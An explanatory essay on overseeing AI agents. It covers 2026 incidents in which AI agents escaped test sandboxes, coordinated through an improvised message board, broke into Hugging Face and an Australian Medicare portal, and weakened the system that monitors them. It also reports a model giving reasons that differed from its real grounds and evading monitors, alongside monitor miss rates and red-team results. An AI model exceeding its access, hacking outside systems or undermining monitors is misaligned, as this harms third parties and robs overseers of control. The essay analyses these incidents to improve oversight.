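Green would require a public agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to cite evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The agency couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved this justification. This should prevent some bad purchases. But evidence gathered before launch comes from reviewers who are new to the system, so the agency would need to repeat the tests later to find out whether reviewers had become worse at oversight as they got used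 to it.

Laux starts from distrust of the overseers themselves. Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, so they limit their powers and let courts review what they do. The EDPS sets out six principles that he derives from this idea:

- Organisations justify in detailed reports why they need the system.
- Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the provider or their institution.
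- Several people or bodies take part in oversight decisions.
- Each overseeing body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge decisions in court.
- Organisations disclose how the oversight works, whether it is genuine and how it performed in tests.

These principles address motives better than most oversight rules do, but they have drawbacks. Rotation, for example, removes people just as they learn what the system's faults look like. Involving several people helps only if they think independently. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of faults would together catch 64% if their misses were unrelated. If the second sees that the first has approved a case and agrees, the pair still catches only 40%. The EDPS therefore distinguishes reviewers who work in sequence from those who judge the same case without knowing each other's answer, since judging separately reduces the bias toward agreement.

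The EDPS adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues and adds what an organisation has to do to meet them. Reviewers need enough time, decent working conditions and expertise in the subject. Their training should include examples of the system's failures, because research suggests that direct exposure to them reduces automation bias. Reviewers must be able to override the system without fear of punishment, and outside auditors should regularly check how much the reviewers depend on it. The EDPS also insists that a reviewer can't make up for a defective system, so developers still have to test it properly before anyone uses it.

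One of its examples shows how a regulator could measure a catch rate. Airport security systems sometimes insert an image of a fictional weapon into an X-ray scan and tell the screener afterwards whether they spotted it. A bank could plant faulty loan recommendations in the same way. If an overseer caught 24 of 60 planted faults, their catch rate for faults of that kind would probably be between 28% and 53%, which is a rough estimate but far more informative than a training certificate.

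The test would probably overstate how well the overseer performs, because planting faults makes them more common and so easier to catch. The bank could also plant only faults it had thought of, and the worst faults may be ones nobody expected. It would have to check separately how many right decisions the overseer changes to wrong ones, because the test measures only how many faults they catch.

Laux acknowledges that such tests are slower and more expensive than checklists. At ten minutes a case, 60 planted faults would take each overseer ten hours. A large bank could spare that time every year. A small company with one part-time overseer would be more likely to rely on tests run by the provider, which has a commercial interest in making them easy to pass.

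## Why did oversight lapse at AI companies with detailed safety policies?

The companies that develop the most advanced AI have expert staff, money for testing, full access to their own models and long safety policies. Even so, in 2026 their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers, mostly during tests or training, and some of these breaches went unnoticed or unreported for weeks. The policies focused on how dangerous a model was and whether its safeguards were adequate. They were less clear about what staff should do when an agent misbehaved in a routine test.

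### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company manages the most serious risks from its models. An internal group of safety leaders assesses what a new model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, then advises the company's leadership. A board committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices. In May 2026, the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how these practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026).

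Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped it. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). One reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company does less good if a close rival carries on, but a close race is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

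The year's lapses came in everyday decisions about how to set up a test, which alerts to act on and whom to tell. The revision doesn't explain them, since the most serious ones happened at OpenAI, and Anthropic later paused some of its riskier training anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Some agents got onto the internet to look for another way to pass and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

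Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

At 30 seconds each, reading all of that would have taken one person about 580 hours. But a single message was enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, and staff had seen this well before July. The technical report by OpenAI records three missed chances to prevent the attack:

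- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board during training, as well as internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to the hacking test. They saw that agents were using a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

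The leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On-call staff had identified it eight days earlier, but the company hadn't got that information to the people who decided whether to restart.

Hugging Face contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI had another internal alert on 19 July, and by 20 July its investigators had linked the attack to the company's own agents.

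OpenAI already used automated monitors on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But even without that system, people noticed signs of trouble three times and investigated the alerts. They may have misjudged the alerts because suspicious activity is normal in a hacking test, so one that would cause alarm at a bank can look like the test working as intended.

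The rules gave staff too little help. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a test. Dependence on the agents explains almost none of the lapse. No customer was using them, so stopping them in June would have done little more than delay research.

METR's report can't establish why staff missed the warnings, because OpenAI's investigation and response were outside its scope. The explanation comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent such an unflattering account. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, but METR says it redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the report. Even the investigators struggled with the volume of material, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

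### Eighty-four days to report a breach

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

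Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents, tabled in the Australian parliament in November, that allow a comparison with the July attack. The table counts days from the first breach in each case.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First breach | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identified its agents' role | 20 July (9 days) | By 12 August (at most 55 days) |
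| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July (9 days) | 10 September (84 days) |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July (10 days) | Late September (about 14 weeks) |

OpenAI failed in two ways during the 84 days. For up to 55 days, it didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. For at least another 29 days, it knew and didn't tell the Australian government. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), but he conceded that it is better to report with partial information. During those 29 days, the portal stayed online with a weakness that its operator didn't know about and others might have found.

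The government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI emailed its notice to a public address for security tips, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later. They took the portal offline on 15 September, after confirming the weakness. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

### What came out, and how

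Another episode became public only through outsiders. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI's agents had taken over the site, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) writes in Fortune that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

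OpenAI replied that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, which is partly true. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. The unclear duty made it hard for anyone to force OpenAI to report the episode, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI chose not to.

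OpenAI told Hugging Face, which had already raised the alarm, on the day OpenAI made the connection. The Australians, who knew nothing, waited four weeks or more. A company has less to gain from staying quiet about something its victim has already discovered, but two cases can't establish a pattern, and OpenAI also needed Hugging Face to replace stolen login details quickly.

Anthropic's known lapses began with misconfigured tests. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during such tests, which dated back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. At least 13 weeks passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report, reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security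 test in May. It gives too little detail to show which safeguard failed or how long Google took to notice.

Commercial haste can't fully explain these failures. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised actions during its own tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

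Comparisons of delays also leave out incidents that nobody has found. OpenAI is reviewing tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day on the review. If it finds older breaches, the longest known delay will grow well past 84 days.

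### Late oversight

This record could be read as evidence that oversight was late rather than absent. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have discovered it otherwise. OpenAI also invited outside investigators and published a report that exposed its own mistakes. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, makes a similar argument about the public accounts of that attack, which the companies revised several times. He argues that dated corrections show what a company knew and when, and that reporting would have failed only if the companies had changed their claims silently.

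In Manheim and Homewood's terms, OpenAI's real-time control failed in June and July, but its oversight after the fact worked weeks later. That later work was valuable because a company has to find a weakness before it can fix it.

The defence is weaker in the Hugging Face case, where the victim caught and contained the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. It is weakest in the wiki case, which outsiders made public. Late review also can't undo every harm. Australia was fortunate that the portal held aggregate statistics and not medical histories.

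Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's review found everything important. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents, with deep access to the company. METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish the basic facts.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and changed its default response to serious alerts. Automated monitors now page staff at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The new rule would probably have changed the outcome on 27 June. The on-call staff had traced that alert to real activity by the agents, so they couldn't have let the test continue just because it seemed tolerable.

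The rule also allows a fast enough response to an attack like the one in July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, which brings the total to an hour. On 11 July, more than 11 hours passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data and the first confirmed command that agents ran on its servers. But if most pages turn out to be false alarms, staff may learn to dismiss them quickly, as programmers do with permission prompts. OpenAI eventually wants severe alerts to stop the activity automatically.

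OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Incidents that are "ready for disclosure" should become public within six business days, according to press coverage quoted in the Australian documents. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI largely decides when an incident is ready.

Detection seems to have become faster, though the new safeguards have already failed at times. On 3 and 6 October, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened the system that monitors for misbehaviour. Each case came to light the same day it happened, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026). But neither reached the highest severity level, so the work didn't stop automatically. OpenAI has since set its automatic reviewer to detect and block such changes. Ghaffary (2026)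 reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI disclosed both cases on 20 October, two weeks after the second, and said it did not "yet have a satisfying explanation" for them.

Governments have mostly relied on companies' promises so far. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company can ignore what an auditor finds. OpenAI already has a board committee and internal controls, so an outside auditor would probably still be the most useful addition. An auditor could find out which tests run without monitors, or ask on-call staff what would make them stop a test.

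A legal duty to report would address the Medicare failure more directly. Australia is considering one for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a duty. The duty would have to start when a company has good reason to suspect a breach. If it started only once the company understood the facts, OpenAI could still have given the same reason for waiting.

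### What ordinary firms can learn

Most firms will never run hacking tests with the safeguards off, so the AI agents they buy are less dangerous than the July attack suggests. OpenAI repeated the test conditions with the instructions and software of its public products, and found that the models' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran this experiment on its own models, but a decrease is plausible.

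The other cases are closer to ordinary work. The agent in the Medicare case was working on a research question, though it too lacked the safeguards of a public product. The two agents in October were writing code, one of the main business uses of agents. A business using agents could therefore face a similar failure, with fewer specialists to notice it and no ability to retrain the model.

A firm is perhaps more likely to be affected by such an incident, as Hugging Face and Services Australia were, than to cause one. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing whose AI agents were behind it, so a firm's own security monitoring can work even against unidentified agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, argues that all companies should rethink how they secure agents. Some remedies take little effort. Someone can read the security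 inbox every few hours, and managers can make sure that whoever decides whether to restart a system has seen the earlier alerts about it.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is harder to copy for a firm whose agent handles customers' orders. OpenAI applies the rule to training and tests, where a pause delays researchers. The firm would lose business each time a false alarm stopped its agent, so its staff have more reason to let the agent run while they investigate. Managers can still decide beforehand which alerts justify stopping the agent, and let the person on duty stop it without asking.

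## Can AI systems take over the checking?

People get tired, lose practice and can't read everything, so AI companies have begun using a second AI system to do the checking. An AI monitor can examine every action before it runs, at any hour, faster than a person could and without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, while Anthropic's classifier kept blocking at the same rate.

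If AI systems took over the checking, people would set the limits and handle the exceptions, which takes far fewer decisions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes such a system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do little damage. Without the AI reviewer, the user would have to approve each of the other 720. The reviewer approves 713 of them and denies seven. The agent then finds a safer route in four cases and asks the user about the other three. The user makes three decisions instead of 720, and so has time to think about each one.

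But nobody looks at the other 713, so the case for AI monitors depends on how many dangerous actions they let through and whether anyone would find out.

### How Claude Code's monitor works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, at launch, most actions did not go through the monitor, which is a classifier. Claude could read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because reading changes nothing and the user could review the edits later. The monitor checked the rest, such as shell commands and requests to websites.

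The classifier receives the user's messages and the action Claude proposes. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous, or the files and web pages Claude has read, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). A separate check scans those files and pages and warns Claude about anything suspicious. But without this context, if Claude proposes cancelling a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's name or made it up. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, such as whether code is about to go somewhere public.

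The classifier has more than 20 default rules for blocking actions, including those that destroy data, leak it or switch off logging. It also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a vague request to tidy up old versions of some code doesn't authorise Claude to delete the copies on a shared server. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

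The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons step by step about the actions that the first flagged, and clears most of the harmless ones. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
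|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose that ten actions in 10,000 are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions. The two stages together would catch about eight and block about 40 harmless ones. Missing one more dangerous action is probably worth it to avoid about 810 false alarms, because users who faced 850 would soon switch the monitor off.

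With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user knows whether they agreed, so asking them would help in these cases. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully checks every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

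### Results from real sessions and simulated attacks

Anthropic later compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to share their data. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval.

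Unlike the experiment with testers, these sessions involved real projects. But users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. If six sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6% and 2.4%. Anthropic published only the percentages. The result is encouraging, but showing that auto mode prevents harm would require rates for all sessions.

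Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, spent two weeks trying to get past the classifier. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the ones that succeeded. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though that figure includes attacks Anthropic had studied. The improvement seems to extend to new attacks. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

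Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude does unprompted, so the 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use. The launch tests suggest that ordinary mistakes are no easier to catch, since an overeager assistant's mistake can look very much like the work it was asked to do. In those tests, the classifier missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of the real cases.

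Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this test is better evidence about the models' own resistance than about the monitor.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

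### What a person adds to the monitor

The counts that Anthropic published from its experiment with testers show how much human approval would add if users kept it alongside the monitor:

| | Monitor blocked it | Monitor allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 1,053 dangerous commands, the monitor alone caught 937 (89.0%). The monitor and the testers together caught 943 (89.6%) and missed the other 110.

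Testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, but only 5% of those the monitor missed (6 of 116), perhaps because those commands looked more harmless. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the monitor's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, one or two deceptive ones could account for much of the overlap between the testers' mistakes and the monitor's.

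This calculation measures what people add when they click through prompts on a project that isn't theirs. A careful expert could add much more. One who recognised 60% of the commands the monitor missed would catch about 70 of the 116. But in real work the expert would have to find them among thousands of harmless actions, which would make volume and fatigue a problem again. It makes more sense to reserve human attention for actions that would be disastrous if they went wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

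### Monitors that make the same mistakes

A company could add a second AI monitor instead of a person. As with two human reviewers, the second adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. It warns that panels of AI judges may be less independent than they look, and that an AI judge may favour models that resemble it. The results show that a set of monitors is likely to look safer than it is if their mistakes are assumed to be unrelated. But they come from test questions and from models that companies have since replaced, so they don't measure how often a current agent and its monitor overlook the same danger.

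Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own models to monitor their own agents, so weaknesses shared by related models are a particular concern. At launch, Claude Code's classifier ran on a Claude model, and Codex's reviewer ran on a GPT model. A monitor from a rival company might have different weaknesses, though less so if all capable models are becoming alike. A sandbox is more independent, because a rule that cuts off internet access doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. Sandboxes can still fail, as OpenAI found in July when its agents got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

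*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from Britain's AI Security Institute, recommends combining methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. It also calls for more research into which methods fail together, which suggests that companies can't yet choose a combination with much confidence.

### Who checks the monitor?

If a second AI system checks the first, something has to check the second, and a third system would need checking too. People can avoid adding ever more checkers by testing the monitoring system themselves instead of approving each action. They can plant dangerous actions and count how many it catches, much as airports test their screeners.

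Testing an overseer with planted cases is much easier when the overseer is an AI monitor than when it is a person. Sixty cases might take a person ten hours, but an AI monitor can get through thousands in that time without tiring. If it catches 300 out of 300, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1%. The test has to be repeated when the developer changes the monitor or the agent, but it's quick to run.

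Realistic test cases are harder to get. Anthropic had only 52 because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session before anyone can record it. As agents improve, such cases will become rarer. Developers can invent more, but a monitor that does well on invented cases may do worse on real ones, as Anthropic's classifier did.

The people who run these tests also rely on AI. An AI model graded the harm in Anthropic's real sessions, so any harm that both it and the classifier missed would have made auto mode look better than it was. Agents can also interfere with monitors directly. In October, OpenAI's agents weakened the system that flags misbehaviour.

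Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, but testers found ways to mislead it into approving actions. They say nobody should treat it as a guarantee, or as protection against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't look.

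### When an AI system's reasoning becomes harder to read

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor can search this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Taylor and colleagues, who interviewed 25 experts, describe the chain of thought as the most informative signal monitors have, but they expect it to get worse unless developers act to preserve it.

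OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the contents of its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes tests in which nobody told Astra to hide anything. A second model acted as a monitor, answering questions about what Astra had done based on Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions. But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when the monitor could read the reasoning, with or without the actions, and easier when it saw only the actions.

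Most of the decline came from Astra writing less, and sometimes almost nothing, before it acted. When it wrote as much as Sol, most of the gap disappeared. Writing less looks more like a side effect of efficiency than concealment. But some of the gap remained. In one set of health questions, material the testers added changed Astra's answers, but Astra gave other grounds for them in its written reasoning.

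OpenAI released Astra partly because it found the model better behaved than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol. But monitors flag only the misbehaviour they detect, so if they miss a larger share of Astra's, the real improvement is smaller than the drop in flags. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and monitors flagged 80 cases, while they flagged 40 for Astra. If they caught 80% of Astra's misbehaviour too, it misbehaved 50 times. If they caught only 60%, it misbehaved about 67 times, a reduction of a third instead of a half.

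According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about its architecture, a looped Transformer. They feared other companies would copy and extend the technique until people couldn't read AI models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

Claude Code's classifier avoids this weakness because it never reads Claude's reasoning. It can work without the reasoning because many of the actions it looks for, such as deleting a database, are obviously dangerous. Taylor and colleagues consider monitoring actions alone a minimum for oversight, but not sufficient. This kind of monitoring works less well when each step looks innocent and only the purpose is harmful.

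Researchers are also trying to train models to report on themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering questions about its own behaviour in ways that match what it did. The trained model scored 0.907, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, when it described its behaviour in the third person, as an outside observer would. Separate models trained on the same data did substantially worse, apparently because they had no access to the model's internal workings. This makes choosing a monitor awkward, because the model itself has the best access but is also the least independent.

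### Using AI to help people judge

AI can support human judgement instead of replacing it. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge reliably alone.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested one such method at Google DeepMind. People and an AI system each judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI system also produced a measure of its confidence, and the researchers sent people the 280 sentences where this measure was lowest.

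| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with the 280 least certain sentences judged by people | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The best combination of AI and human judgment made about 167 errors, compared with about 236 for the AI alone, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. This worked because people without help were more accurate than the AI, judging 71.3% of the 280 sentences correctly compared with the AI's 60.5%.

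People made more accurate judgements when an AI showed them search results and quotations. When it also showed its reasoning and verdict, they did better where it was right but worse where it was wrong, with no overall gain. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people are difficult to help when they can see the answer of an AI that is usually, but not always, right.

After the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them perform worse than they would with no help. Jain and colleagues also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere.

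People added 3.6 percentage points here, compared with 0.6 in the experiment with dangerous commands. The people here had important advantages: judging was their whole task, several of them voted on each sentence, and they mostly saw cases where the AI was likely to be wrong. The method can't help when an AI system is confident and mistaken, because those cases never reach a person.

A recommendation can still be useful if people can check it quickly. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Los Angeles court staff get about four minutes to review each case file, which averages about 55 pages. The assistant recommends whether a case meets each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passages. In a trial with 66 law students, those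 who used it were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement. The students had more time than court staff do, so the trial doesn't show how carefully a hurried lawyer would check the highlighted passages.

Both studies could measure accuracy because people had already worked out the right answers. Trained research assistants had labelled the court cases, and high-quality human raters had labelled the sentences. Scalable oversight matters most for work that even experts can't judge. Researchers will find it much harder to tell in those cases whether the help is improving people's judgement or just making them more confident.

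### Is this still human oversight?

OpenAI's documentation calls its automated approval "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the same actions need approval as before. People still write the rules, deal with the exceptions and can switch the system off. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra inside the company also alerts staff who can stop the work. On this view, people oversee an agent much as engineers oversee fuel injection, by setting limits and testing the equipment. If oversight exists to reduce harm, insisting on a human reviewer who stops 13.6% of dangerous commands makes little sense when a machine stops 89%.

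The opposite answer starts from what the person knows. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to understand enough about a system's actions to intervene effectively. Someone who hears about three actions in 10,000 knows little about the rest and gets little of the practice that would help them judge those three. The title of the paper by Trębacz and colleagues describes the agent as acting "without synchronous human oversight".

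An AI monitor can judge whether an action breaks a rule, but people have to decide whether the rule still reflects what they want. Jain and colleagues argue that people's values change, and that people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions about human preferences. They add that a sufficiently capable AI system might sabotage the checking, so people shouldn't fully trust AI judges without better ways to supervise them.

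Both answers can be right about different overseers. If a company regularly tests its monitor, investigates what the monitor missed and can withdraw it, people at the company are still monitoring the system and can correct it. This is human oversight even though no person approves each action. A private user who has accepted the default does none of this. The provider now oversees the agent on the user's behalf, which may protect the user better than the old prompts did, but the user cannot tell whether the monitor works. If the provider doesn't test the monitor either, the oversight exists in name only, even if the monitor blocks many actions.

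## Can oversight improve as a technology spreads?

An AI company that tests its monitor and fixes what the monitor missed may oversee its agents better next year than it does now. Other overseers may improve too, since today's oversight may be poor partly because it is new. People have had decades to learn to run factories, aircraft and computer networks safely, but most users have had AI agents for a year or two at most.

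### The case for AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They argue that it may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

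A company can release an AI product to millions of people overnight, but firms take years to reorganise their work around it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised productivity. Productivity rose when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

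Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations make decisions about people by predicting things such as crime or child abuse, and most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. If adoption stays slow, overseers can find faults while few people depend on the system.

One of their own examples shows that caution doesn't always come first. Epic, a health software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The fault came to light only after hospitals had started using the tool.

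On control, Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the case against approving each action. If a person must approve everything, either that person becomes a rubber stamp or a less careful competitor wins. But they call this an extreme form of oversight and list many others, including:

- audits, before release and at intervals afterwards
- monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong
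- fail-safes, which return a system to a safe state when it malfunctions
- circuit breakers, which stop it automatically at a set threshold, like those that regulators introduced for share trading after the "flash crash" of 2010
- least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task needs
- designs that let people reverse what the system has done.

Several of these measures work even when nobody notices a fault, because they limit the damage it can do. Fourteen undetected faults that staff can easily undo may be less serious than four that they can't.

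Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of the improvement, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. A handful of companies can't prove that safety brings success, but the essay gives a good reason why it might in this industry. People can easily blame a crash on the car, which immediately damages the manufacturer's reputation.

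The harms of social media are much harder to trace to a product than those of transport. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that market forces have arguably failed with social media and that regulators have been slow. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A chatbot's advice about a marriage is clearly more like social media.

### What has happened since

Programmers adopted AI exceptionally fast, so in software the argument can't rest on slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue instead that people still decide what to build and remain accountable for what they deliver. Supervising agents then becomes most of a software engineer's job. They describe the viral reports of unsupervised agents deleting databases as "man bites dog" stories, newsworthy because such carelessness is unusual.

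News coverage is a poor guide to how common carelessness is. A deleted database gets attention because the damage is obvious, whereas a security hole may go unnoticed for years. Eventually, almost a third of code changes at the company He and colleagues studied received no human review, and no dramatic failure followed. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that better data on poorly supervised AI use is one of the most critical needs. They also cite a dataset in which code that users accepted without supervision introduced security holes at nine times the rate of human-written code, though the developers in the dataset had volunteered and may not be typical.

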